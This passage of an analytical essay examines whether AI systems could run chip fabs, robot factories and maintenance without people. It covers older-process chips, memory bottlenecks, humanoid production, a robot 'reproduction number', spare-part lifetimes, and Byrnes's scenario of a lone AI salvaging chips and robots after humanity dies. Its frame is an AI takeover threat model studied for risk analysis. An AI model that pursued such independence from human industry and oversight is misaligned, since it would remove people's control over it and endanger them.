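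The base would also need far more silicon. A million AIs on Binder's servers would use about 270,000 accelerators, cut from about 4,500 wafers if no chips were faulty. Running the same AIs on 90-nanometre chips would take 180 times as much silicon, or about 800,000 wafers. A large fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month could make those in 16 months. Older transistors also switch more slowly, which could make the number of wafers needed several times higher.

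*AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that older AI chips raise overall costs at least tenfold, which makes it virtually impossible to compete at the frontier. The tenfold figure fits the table. A base with no competitors could still use older chips by adding more panels and wafers.

*Defying Moore* finds a much smaller penalty, because AI chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. In its model, arithmetic runs 14.5 times faster on a 3-nanometre chip than on a 12-nanometre one. But if arithmetic takes 64 per cent of the running time and most of the rest is waiting for data, the whole job runs only 2.9 times faster. The article argues a specialised 12-nanometre chip could even beat the H100, though its evidence is a simulated design. It also assumes the older chip gets the same fast memory as the newer one.

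### Why memory may run out first

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, provides the best evidence on making AI chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Memory limits its production more than logic does. Its manufacturer, SMIC, uses quadruple patterning to make fine patterns with older, longer-wavelength light. On one layer, SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the process reduces the spacing to 32 nanometres.

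*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made this way. The chip has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which uses EUV. But the method needs more masks and more exact alignment, and the chip is inefficient. Apple's low-power processor core is 20 per cent faster than Huawei's best core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Apple's newer process and better design.

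Huawei's most powerful accelerator, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, which together will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Only about 240,000 of them will use stacked memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which China makes in quantity, and the remaining 510,000 or so will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in.

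SMIC seems to have logic capacity to spare. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced fabs could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that making millions of Ascend chips a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers. But SMIC still relies on imported immersion lithography tools, so while Huawei's chips show what a loop could make without EUV, they don't show that machines could easily build the rest of the equipment.

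Huawei has adapted to the shortage by splitting the work between two versions of its chip. The version with slower memory processes the user's request, which takes many calculations for each piece of data. The version with stacked memory generates the answer, which requires reading the model's parameters repeatedly.

Moving data also uses a lot of energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) reports that arithmetic on a 16-bit number takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching the number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as doing the arithmetic. Better logic has not helped much. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) reports that the energy for arithmetic fell about threefold between 45 and 7 nanometres, while reading ordinary memory stayed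 at 1,300 picojoules per 64 bits. Stacked memory takes 250 to 450 picojoules for the same amount of data.

Old logic is less of a handicap when reading memory takes much more energy than arithmetic. Suppose a model uses 37 billion 8-bit parameters for each token. Reading them takes about 1.5 joules, and the arithmetic takes about 0.01. If the arithmetic took 30 times as much energy, the total would rise by only about a fifth. But if a hundred AIs share each reading of the parameters, memory takes only 0.015 joules per token, and the same change raises the total about thirteenfold. Data centres share readings whenever they can, so the handicap would be greatest for a large, efficient fleet.

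Another option is to do the calculations inside the memory. *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021) describes NeuRRAM, a 130-nanometre chip that stores parameters as electrical resistances and multiplies by passing signals through them. Moving the design to 7 nanometres would cut its energy use only about eightfold, compared with nearly fortyfold for ordinary logic in the table. NeuRRAM has about three million memory cells, so a large language model would need more than ten thousand such chips. Results from other designs are mixed. Lee and Bruck report that UPMEM claimed a twentyfold gain for its memory chips with built-in processors, but in independent tests on databases, energy use ranged from 20 per cent lower to 58 per cent higher.

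### Fabs in a room or a garage

The smallest working fabs use Japan's Minimal Fab system, which the national research institute AIST developed to process wafers half an inch (12.5 millimetres) across. Each machine is about 30 centimetres wide and does one job. The wafers travel in sealed capsules, so the room does not have to be a cleanroom, and a small projector prints the pattern without a mask. The developers aimed for a complete line costing about 500 million yen, a thousandth of the price of a large fab. Users have made sensors and simple circuits with features of around a micrometre, but they still buy the wafers, gases, chemicals and machines.

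Sam Zeloof built an even cheaper line in a garage in New Jersey. Zeloof's first chip, in 2018, had six transistors. The second, in 2021, had 100, with 10-micrometre features like those of Intel's first processor. Zeloof made twelve copies of it, using a modified video projector and a microscope to form the patterns. The wafers came from a surplus batch of 25 that Zeloof bought for $45, already factory-coated with the insulating film and silicon layer that are hardest to make at home. The furnace, vacuum equipment and chemicals were also made elsewhere.

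University laboratories can do more. One at Berkeley has made 350-nanometre chips on six-inch wafers. In 2019 a team at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 carbon-nanotube transistors, and in 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors made from an atom-thick material. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. These laboratories buy nearly all their equipment and materials, and they have skilled staff who can fix a process when it starts to fail.

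Several companies want to make finer patterns with simpler machines. Zeloof co-founded one of them, Atomic Semi, to build small fabs. Substrate, another American startup, uses X-rays from a particle accelerator. Canon sells a machine that presses the pattern into the resist with a stamp, so it doesn't need the lenses or short-wavelength light source. But the stamp has to carry the pattern at its final size, while the pattern on an ordinary mask is four times larger. Any flaw in the stamp also appears on every chip.

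An electron beam can draw finer patterns than EUV can print, using much the same technology as an electron microscope, but it is slow. With a typical resist and a 10-nanoampere beam, drawing one layer of an 8-square-centimetre chip takes about four and a half hours, and twenty layers take nearly four days. Matching the weak 15-watt EUV machine in the earlier example would take about 1,800 such beams. Mask makers have machines with many parallel beams that are roughly a hundred times faster, but those machines use advanced chips to steer the beams.

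### Crude controllers and distant minds

Most machines in the loop don't need advanced chips. Intel's 386 processor of 1985 had 275,000 transistors with features of about 1.5 micrometres, and factories were already controlling machine tools with simpler chips. A fab that can make micrometre-scale features could therefore produce motor controllers and some sensors, which would shrink the starter pack of electronics that Feynman's Autofac has to import.

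Ellery goes further in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), proposing self-copying machines on the Moon that would use vacuum tubes instead of chips. A machine could make the tubes from nickel, tungsten, glass and an iron alloy, without very pure silicon. Ellery would wire them into simple analogue neural networks. A circuit with two artificial neurons steered a small rover around obstacles, but Ellery's group had not yet printed any electronics.

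Vacuum tubes might control a robot's wheels, but they use far too much power to run the AI that directs it. ENIAC, an American computer of 1945, used about 18,000 tubes and 150 kW to do 5,000 additions a second. At that efficiency, one petaFLOP/s would take power equal to about a sixth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A base with crude controllers would still need a data centre with much better chips to direct them.

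Those chips could probably be as old as the 65- or 90-nanometre generation. At Carlsmith's central figure, each AI would need at least a wafer of silicon and 8 to 11 kW, several times the power Binder allows for a robot's body. That is a lot of power and silicon, but it is possible, especially for a small base. A thousand AIs at 90 nanometres would use 11 megawatts. Memory makers of that period sold one-gigabit chips, and about 5,400 of them would hold one copy of DeepSeek-V3, which many AIs could share. Linking so many slow chips would use more energy and add delays. Nobody is known to have run a large modern model on hardware this old.

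With 250-nanometre chips, the same thousand AIs would need 180 megawatts. That might be acceptable if each AI needed only a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure, which DeepSeek-V3's use of computing suggests is possible. With one-micrometre chips they would need 3 gigawatts, so fabs that fit in a room or a garage could make controllers but not practical chips for running capable AI.

Training would also take longer. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4 takes about 10²⁵ calculations. The computers running the million AIs could do that in about three hours at full speed, but those running a thousand AIs would need four months. A small base might do better to keep the models it started with and use its computers to run them.

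## Robots that make robots

Chips can direct machines, but a base without people also needs robots to unload ore, change pump seals and install new accelerators in their racks. The base therefore has to make robots as well as chips.

An industrial arm is a simpler robot than a humanoid. It usually has six joints, stands on a fixed base, runs on mains power and keeps most of its electronics in a nearby cabinet. A humanoid has several times as many joints and carries its own battery, cameras and computer. In its *BotQ* announcement, the American humanoid maker Figure equates 100,000 robots with three million actuators, or 30 per robot. An actuator is the motor, gearing and bearings that move a joint.

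### Inside the joints

An electric motor spins too fast and too weakly to move a limb directly, so a reducer lowers the speed and increases the force. In one common type, a thin steel cup with 200 teeth around its outside sits in a rigid ring with 202. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, which presses the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. Each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn, so the joint moves 100 times more slowly than the motor. The cup flexes thousands of times a minute, so it must be made of very clean steel and have accurately cut teeth.

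Some humanoids also have roller screws, which push and pull a limb. Threaded rollers surround a threaded shaft and share the load, so all their threads have to match to within a few micrometres. Manufacturers harden the steel and then grind the threads on specialised machines, which is slow.

The motor's magnets start as an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. A factory crushes the alloy to a fine powder, presses it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and bakes it into a solid block, keeping oxygen away throughout.

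The shares in the table are approximate.

| Part | How factories make it | Main suppliers | Work that still needs hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Stack thin steel sheets, wind copper wire, glue in magnets | China (about 90% of magnets) | Setting up winding machines, joining fine wires |
| Reducers | Cut and grind gear teeth | Japan, increasingly China | Matching and testing parts |
| Roller screws | Grind hardened threads | A few firms in Europe and China | Set-up, inspection, fitting rollers |
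| Bearings | Forge and grind rings, sort balls by size | Large groups in Europe and Japan, many Chinese firms | Little, for common sizes |
| Batteries | Coat foils, roll or stack them, add electrolyte | China (over three-quarters of cells) | Repairs and faults |
| Sensors and chips | Fabs, then automatic placement on circuit boards | As for other chips | Mounting and calibration |
| Wiring | Cut, strip and bundle cables | Many countries, often with low wages | Most of the routing and plugging in |
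| Structure | Cast, stamp, mould or machine | Many countries | Loading and finishing |

Wiring was already a problem in 2004, when Freitas and Merkle found that machines could place components on circuit boards at high speed, but people still did most of the work of routing cables, mounting optics and fitting sensors. A cable changes shape whenever something touches it, so a robot can't rely on finding it where it was. Designers can sometimes remove the cable. Figure did this in the wrist of its third robot, Figure 03, because the forearm was the part that failed most often in the previous model.

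Figure machined most of that earlier robot from solid metal. For the new one it switched to casting, stamping and moulding, and parts that took more than a week to machine now take under 20 seconds to make. This makes sense for thousands of robots, but a base that needed only a few hundred a year might do better to keep machining the parts, because each steel mould is itself hard to machine and would sit idle most of the time.

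### FANUC's unmanned factory

According to Freitas and Merkle, a study backed by the Japanese government from 1973 to 1976 included "self-reproduction" among its goals and described a factory where ten people would do the work of 750. In January 1981 Fujitsu Fanuc, now FANUC, opened a $38 million plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots made other robots. The plant ran unattended for one or two shifts out of three.

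The company planned for 100 staff and $70 million of output in the first year, rising within five years to 200 staff and $300 million. That would have been less than a tenth of the workforce usually needed for that output. The plant lost money and eventually closed.

FANUC tried again in 1998 with a plant where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a three-dimensional camera and six force sensors to correct for slightly misplaced parts. The company built its millionth robot in 2023. It is still far from running without people. It employs about 10,000 worldwide, though many work in sales, service and other product lines, so the total doesn't show how many work on robots.

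Robots at FANUC assemble robots from finished parts. If people spend 500 hours making the parts of a robot and 20 hours assembling them, a fully automatic assembly line would remove less than 4 per cent of the labour. People would still work the other 500 hours in foundries, bearing works, magnet plants and chip fabs, and in the mines that supply them.

### Humanoid factories in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid makers have revived the idea, and their output is growing fast. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Chinese companies made over 97 per cent of those shipped in the first half of the year (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). AgiBot led with 9,700 and Unitree followed with more than 7,000.

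Estimates of humanoid robot shipments for that half-year range from 19,100 to over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). They may differ partly because they define "humanoid" differently. The Chinese company UBTECH reported selling 16,123, but only 921 were full-size, and Counterpoint counted about a thousand.

Few of these robots do factory work. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026) reports that more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots.

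With its new plant in Liuzhou, UBTECH comes closest to advertising robots that build robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the plant started production in September and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year. UBTECH's own robots unstack, load and carry materials there beside human staff, and robotic arms help with assembly. The humanoids therefore mostly move materials, which is useful but a small part of making a robot.

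In March 2025 Figure planned to have its humanoids carrying materials and assembling parts on its own production line within the year. It also automated two narrower jobs: greasing gearboxes, and testing battery cells and loading them into packs. Its first line has a stated capacity of 12,000 robots a year. Figure later reported demonstrating a rate of one robot an hour, which would yield 1,000 in six weeks of nonstop production. According to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, the company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by November 2026, about a year after unveiling the model. Figure says the robot costs 90 per cent less than its predecessor.

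Figure assembles actuators, hands, batteries and finished robots itself, but it buys individual parts and has had to vet hundreds of suppliers. Even if humanoids took over every job in its factory, those suppliers would still need people. More than 80 per cent of its robots passed their final tests at the first attempt, so up to one in five needed someone to find out what was wrong.

Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in California in October 2026, according to Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to make a million a year there, but that Elon Musk does not expect large-scale production until around the end of 2027. Tesla's actual output is a tiny fraction of the target.

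### A reproduction number for robots

An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Robots can be judged in a similar way. Let H be the hours a robot works in its life, and L the hours of labour needed to make it, counting every supplier back to the mine. The reproduction number is then:

N = H/L

If N is below 1, the robots wear out faster than they can build replacements, however many there are at the start. If N is above 1, they spend 1/N of their working hours building replacements and have the rest for chips, power stations and everything else.

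Nobody has added up L for a real robot, but a robot's price gives a rough idea of it. Binder's growth estimates assume a $30,000 robot body that does work worth $30 an hour. If the whole price ultimately went on labour at that wage, the body would represent 1,000 hours of work, which a robot working round the clock could do in six weeks.

A robot that failed for good after one week would work 168 hours, so N would be 0.17. One that lasted two years would work 17,520 hours, so N would be 17.5 and the robot would spend less than 6 per cent of its time replacing itself.

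That is a wide margin, but price is an imperfect measure of labour. Part of the price is profit, rent and tax, which makes the estimate of 1,000 hours too high. Low wages have the opposite effect. If the average worker in the supply chain earned $10 an hour instead of $30, the same $30,000 would pay for 3,000 hours. The computing that directs the robot also requires labour.

Today's robots also cost more. UBTECH's revenue per full-size robot in the first half of 2026 was about 640,000 yuan ($96,000). At $30 an hour, that equals 3,200 hours of work, or 19 weeks round the clock.

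Repairs and slow work reduce the margin further. If a robot works at a fraction s of a person's speed, and its repairs take M hours of labour over its life, including the labour in the spare parts, then:

N = (sH − M)/L

Timothy Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Suppose a replacement actuator takes a thirtieth of the labour in the whole body, plus five hours to fit and test, and that the robot loses no time while waiting:

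| Robot | Labour to make it | N |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, fails for good after a week | 1,000 hours | 0.17 |
| $30,000, two years, no repairs | 1,000 hours | 17.5 |
| $30,000, two years, new actuator every week | 1,000 hours | 13.5 |
| $96,000, two years, no repairs | 3,200 hours | 5.5 |
| $96,000, two years, new actuator every week | 3,200 hours | 1.8 |
| The same, working at half a person's speed | 3,200 hours | Below zero |

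Weekly breakdowns alone are therefore survivable if robots can do the repairs. The danger comes when robots take a lot of work to build, break down often and work slowly. In the last row, the robot does less work than its own repairs require.

Lee also suggests that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could get by with ones that broke down weekly and "just constantly repair or replace them". Repair might work, but the robots could not build replacements fast enough. If each robot lasted a week, keeping a thousand running would take 52,000 replacements a year. Building those would take 52 million hours of labour even at Binder's estimate of 1,000 hours per robot, and the robots could supply fewer than nine million.

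Forethought estimates a longer payback time of about five months, assuming a $100,000 robot that works day and night at twice an average person's pace. But multiplying robots that fast would also require new factories. A robot's price today covers only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner pays off the factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled in one year, owners would have to pay for the new factories ten times as fast. Forethought therefore estimates that doubling the number of robots and the other machines needed would take about a year.

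N is also calculated as if all hours of labour were interchangeable. A robot that carries boxes nonstop for two years works 17,520 hours, but none of those hours helps if the job that still needs doing is fitting the rollers into a roller screw.

### Hands or control

Cotra and Lee disagree about what keeps robots from such jobs. Lee thinks their bodies aren't good enough, especially their hands. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which people judge using the dense touch sensors in their hands. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't even have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so an AI has little data to learn from. She also gives the usual reply, that a robot could combine other sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for poor cameras.

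Cotra thinks control is the larger bottleneck. If so, better AI would make existing robot bodies much more useful, and factories already make tens of thousands of them a year.

Remote-controlled machines offer some evidence for Cotra's view, because they pair a robot's body with a person's skill. For years, surgeons have stitched blood vessels using robots with small two-jawed tools, mostly without feeling what the tools touched, so a simple hand can do very delicate work under good control. But the same machines also support Lee's view on durability, because hospitals typically have to discard the tools after ten to twenty operations.

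Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for instance with bigger knobs. A new industrial base could design its machines this way from the start. This approach would help less with existing fabs and power stations, whose bolts and connectors suit human fingers.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk blamed hands, durability and AI for the delay to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same hurdles. Figure, another humanoid maker, has responded with a new hand that has far more actuators, which may improve dexterity but adds parts that can fail.

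The most detailed results come from a BMW plant in South Carolina, where Figure's second robot loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of work and 90,000 parts over an 11-month deployment. The robot had to place parts to within 5 millimetres, and the line allowed 84 seconds for each set of three. The totals imply an average of 150 seconds a set, though the robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line.

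Figure's target was to load more than 99 per cent of sets correctly, with no human help during a shift. A ten-hour shift has about 430 sets at 84 seconds each, so a robot could meet the accuracy target and still get four wrong. Assembly Magazine says Figure did not share data on how well the robots met its goals. The company's descriptions also warrant some caution, because in early 2025 it spoke of a "fleet" at BMW, while BMW told Fortune (2025) that only one robot was working at any given time, outside production hours.

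Agility, another American company, reports 65,000 hours of operation for its Digit robots, equivalent to one robot working nonstop for about seven and a half years, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). At one warehouse, Digits have moved more than 100,000 plastic crates from mobile robots to conveyors. These totals show that humanoids can do repetitive work for long periods, but a fleet total doesn't give the time between failures, which is needed to calculate the reproduction number.

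Progress in control is easier to see. Figure trained a controller entirely in simulation, on thousands of randomised terrains, and the robot then climbed real stairs without further training. Earlier versions had needed an operator to step in. Climbing stairs is an easier test than handling objects, since simulators represent a foot on a hard step much better than fingers on a soft cable. Still, Cotra's explanation fits the slow spread of humanoids into skilled work better than Lee's does. Durability is a separate problem, because better control can reduce the strain on a gearbox but can't stop it from wearing out.

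### The case for fewer joints

Simple machines last longer partly because they have fewer parts that can break. If actuators fail at random after an average of 10,000 hours of work, a humanoid with 30 of them will have a failure about every 333 hours, or two weeks of continuous work. An arm with six joints will average about ten weeks between failures. For a humanoid to average two years between actuator failures, each actuator would have to last an average of sixty years.

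Lee expects companies to keep choosing specialised machines for this reason. An arm bolted to the floor may do 90 per cent of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, while a person brings it boxes of parts and fixes it when it breaks. Lee sees the number of humanoids as an important signal, because specialised robots could spread through industry for decades and still leave people doing an essential 1 per cent of the work.

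Without people, machines would have to fill that gap, but they would not need legs. A cart can bring the boxes, and a two-armed robot on wheels can do many of the jobs in between. The Chinese company Galbot makes such a robot for heavy factory work, and it announced in March 2026 that a production line at the battery maker CATL had passed its acceptance checks. Forethought expects humanoids to be common at first, because most equipment suits human bodies, and more efficient shapes to replace them later. It also expects whole sets of factories to reproduce together, because a single robot probably could not copy itself.

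Each new kind of specialised machine adds to the parts, tools and spares that a small base must make, even if the base needs only one of it. Sharing actuators between machines would limit this. Figure uses more than ten types of actuator in a single robot. A base that could manage with three or four across its arms, carts and humanoids would need fewer production lines and could take parts from one broken machine to mend another.

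## Maintenance, spare parts and living off existing equipment

An industrial base can keep going for a while by taking parts from one broken machine to mend another, but eventually it needs new parts. To avoid shrinking, it must make at least enough of each item every year to equal the number in use divided by the item's service life in years.

### Replacing ten million chips

By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper accelerators, the generation that includes the H100, and three million Blackwells, according to company figures that Epoch AI reports. The figures exclude China. A Hopper has one large processor chip and a Blackwell has two, so this fleet contains ten million processor chips. If each lasts five years, keeping the fleet at that size takes two million new chips a year. A wafer holds about 60, of which 27 would work at the 45 per cent yield in the earlier examples.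 The fleet would need about 74,000 wafers a year, or 6,200 a month, which is about an eighth of the 50,000 a month that a large fab can start.

Doubling the fleet in a year would take ten million chips on top of the two million replacements, or six times the output needed for replacement alone. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years. The last row of the table uses a more optimistic figure, discussed below.

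| Service life | Wafers a month to stay the same size | Wafers a month to double in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10,300 | 41,200 |
| 5 years | 6,200 | 37,000 |
| 6 years | 5,100 | 36,000 |
| 11 years | 2,800 | 33,700 |

Service life matters a lot to a base that only maintains itself, but very little to one that is growing fast. These wafers are only for the processors. A Blackwell also has at least 64 memory chips of a little over a square centimetre each, which together take more than four times as much silicon as its processors. The memory fab would therefore have to be larger than the processor fab.

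Today's chip industry makes far more AI chips than are needed to replace old ones. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). At that pace it would ship 3.2 million a year, more than twice the 1.4 million a year needed to replace a fleet of seven million accelerators every five years.

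A base with only 10,000 two-chip accelerators would need 2,000 new ones a year, or about three wafers a week, but its fab would still need nearly every kind of machine that a busy fab has.

### How long the hardware lasts

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the exact lifetimes of AI hardware "a matter of controversy". People disagree partly because they use "lifetime" to mean different things. The big cloud companies spread the cost of their accelerators over five or six years in their accounts. Fortune (2026) quotes an argument that the real life is much shorter, because a chip is obsolete once it earns less than it costs to own and run, even if it still works.

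Wear is harder to measure. Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, inferred from Meta's records that about 9 per cent of H100s fail each year. If that rate stayed constant, the average H100 would last about eleven years. But Meta's chips were young, and failures may become more common as chips age.

Amazon's cloud division said it had never retired a server with A100s, which date from 2020 (Goedecke, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*). Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) say Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Neither example gives the share of chips that failed. Still, five years looks like a cautious estimate of chip life for a base that keeps its chips cool and doesn't need them to be fast.

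The remaining figures in the table are rough engineering values, which heat, dust and hard use can shorten considerably.

| Equipment | Service life (years) | New ones a year per 1,000 in use | What tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 3–11 | 90–330 | Chip faults, solder joints |
| Hard disks | 4–7 | 140–250 | Bearings, read heads |
| Server fans | 5–8 | 125–200 | Bearings |
| Inverters | 10–15 | 67–100 | Capacitors, power transistors |
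| Lithium-ion storage | 10–15 | 67–100 | Gradual loss of capacity |
| Fab tools | 20–30 | 33–50 | Pumps, seals, optics, chamber parts |
| Solar panels | 25–35 | 29–40 | Seals, solder joints |
| Transformers | 30–40 | 25–33 | Paper insulation |

A low failure rate doesn't always mean a long life. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.051 per cent of the switches that connect servers crash or have a critical error each month. At that rate, a switch would have one such fault about every 160 years, but no switch will last that long. The rate describes equipment whose fans and capacitors have not yet aged.

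Not every failure destroys a part. The same paper reports that Meta had to restart a training run on 992 A100s more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours. If each restart had meant a dead accelerator, Meta would have been losing them at a rate of nearly two-thirds a year. Most of the interruptions must have had another cause or a quick fix.

GPU errors take hardware out of use for a time. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large research computer, and projected that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more hardware than the work requires.

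### What runs out first

Turyshev's measure of endurance, the usable reserve divided by the yearly shortfall, shows which part a base must learn to make first. Suppose a base with 1,000 servers makes no parts at all:

| Part | In use | Service life | Used up each year | Spares | Spares last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 6,000 | 6 years | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 years |
| Transformers | 20 | 40 years | 0.5 | 2 | 4 years |
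| Accelerators | 8,000 | 5 years | 1,600 | 16,000 | 10 years |

The base must be making fans within 18 months, although a fan is far simpler than an accelerator. If the stocks of spare fans and accelerators were equally large relative to the number in use, the part with the shorter life would run out first. A part sets the deadline only if the equipment can't run without it, so the small fans no longer set it if one large wall fan can cool the whole room.

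The base may need to start first on a part that runs out later, if replacing it takes long enough. Suppose the existing fans last eighteen months and the existing chips last ten years. If a fan workshop takes six months to set up, the base can wait a year before starting on it, but if a chip industry takes twelve years, the base should have started two years ago.

Some spares also go bad on the shelf. Photoresist usually keeps for about a year at most, and rubber seals harden. The essential parts that wear out fastest are probably inside the fab. An etching machine may last for decades, but its plasma eats away the ring around the wafer, often within weeks or months. These rings are made of silicon, quartz or silicon carbide. A base that used a stockpile of spare accelerators to delay chip production would have to start making small parts like these as soon as it started making chips.

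### Mending the tools that mend

A base has repair closure if it can keep all its equipment working, including the equipment it uses for repairs. If a server stops, a test instrument first has to locate the fault, which could be in the accelerator, the power supply, a cable or the software. To replace a failed part, the base needs a spare and a robot that can fit it. The instrument will drift out of calibration and the robot's gripper will wear, so the base also needs tools to recalibrate the instrument and repair the gripper.

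Repair tools also need repairs, but this chain can end because the same few tools can mend one another. Mending them still adds work. Suppose every 100 hours of machine work causes 10 hours of repairs. Those 10 hours wear the repair machines enough to cause another hour of repairs, and so on, for a total of about 11.1 hours. If every 100 hours of work instead causes 50 hours of repairs, the total is 100 hours, and the base spends as much time on repairs as on everything else. If it causes 100 hours of repairs, the base can never catch up.

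*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone, including repair, self-diagnosis, spare parts supply and the replacement of worn-out hardware. Yamakawa drew up the list with ChatGPT's help, then asked several language models how hard each item would be. The paper concludes that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century without human help. That figure is very weak evidence because it rests on general impressions from 2024 models. The list is more useful because it treats diagnosis and spare parts as separate problems from building the machines.

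Maintenance may already be holding back much simpler robots. In conversation with Cotra, Lee describes Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch orders at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well six years ago, and the company has grown a great deal since, but they are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but suspects some mix of reliability, ease of repair and the cost of the people who look after them. Lee also mentions people who climb telephone poles and move through crawl spaces to fix fibre-optic cables. A base on a single site could avoid much of that work.

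### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

AI Impacts argued that an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who repair the grid and make its chips. One reader objected that the post overlooked obvious partial remedies. The main one is to salvage the world's existing equipment, which the AI could use for years before it had to make more.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the case for salvage with a minimal example. He imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving behind one AI as capable as John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots. Each additional chip and panel the robots collect can run another copy of the AI. The robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair each other. Byrnes grants that this growing population would take a long time to become able to run a semiconductor supply chain, but thinks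 it would have as long as it needed.

A critic replied that the generators supporting the AI would break within weeks or months and that the grid would collapse within days. The two sides were imagining different situations:

| | Byrnes | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Panels and batteries cut off from the grid | Power stations and a grid that need constant attention |
| Computing per robot | About one chip | Much more, at least for the first such AIs |
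| Usable stock | Chips and panels in homes and data centres, good for decades with care | Equipment that soon fails without industry behind it |

The dispute about power was partly a misunderstanding. When Byrnes pointed out that the panels didn't depend on the grid, the critic agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Many home solar systems do shut down when the grid fails, but an able electrician could rewire them. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kW, which 15 square metres of panels can supply in a sunny place if an electric car's battery stores power for the night. The critic's point still applies to an AI that runs in a large data centre, which would need its own power supply ready beforehand or would have to move to smaller sites very quickly.

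The amount of computing each robot needs matters more. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the world had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. These could run 40 million AIs at Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, or 400,000 at the top of his range. Byrnes describes an extreme view in which each robot would need 10,000 good GPUs. The chips could then run only 2,000 robots, which might never manage to build a chip industry.

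Current models support Byrnes's side better, though one chip is not enough to run them. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at eight bits each, so the model needs nine H100s just to hold them. Many robots could share that one copy of the model.

Byrnes guesses that data centres hold hundreds of millions of GPUs, which seems too high, but there are still plenty for a small base. If it ran 100,000 accelerators and lost 9 per cent of them a year, a store of a million would last about 110 years. Some would spoil sooner, since capacitors dry out and abandoned buildings leak, flood and burn. Rapid growth would use up the stock much faster. A population that started with 100 accelerators and doubled every year would be using all 20 million within eighteen years.

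The two robots are the most fragile part of this scenario. If each fails at random about every 1,000 hours and the other needs 10 hours to repair it, both will be broken at once after nearly six years on average. If finding and fitting a part takes 100 hours, that falls to about nine months. One sceptic also expects robots built from salvage to be less reliable than the originals, and the originals to wear out while building them. The AI's first task would therefore be to find more robots, because with even a few dozen working, a single unlucky breakdown would no longer matter. There are millions of industrial robots and tens of thousands of humanoids to choose from.

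### What salvage changes

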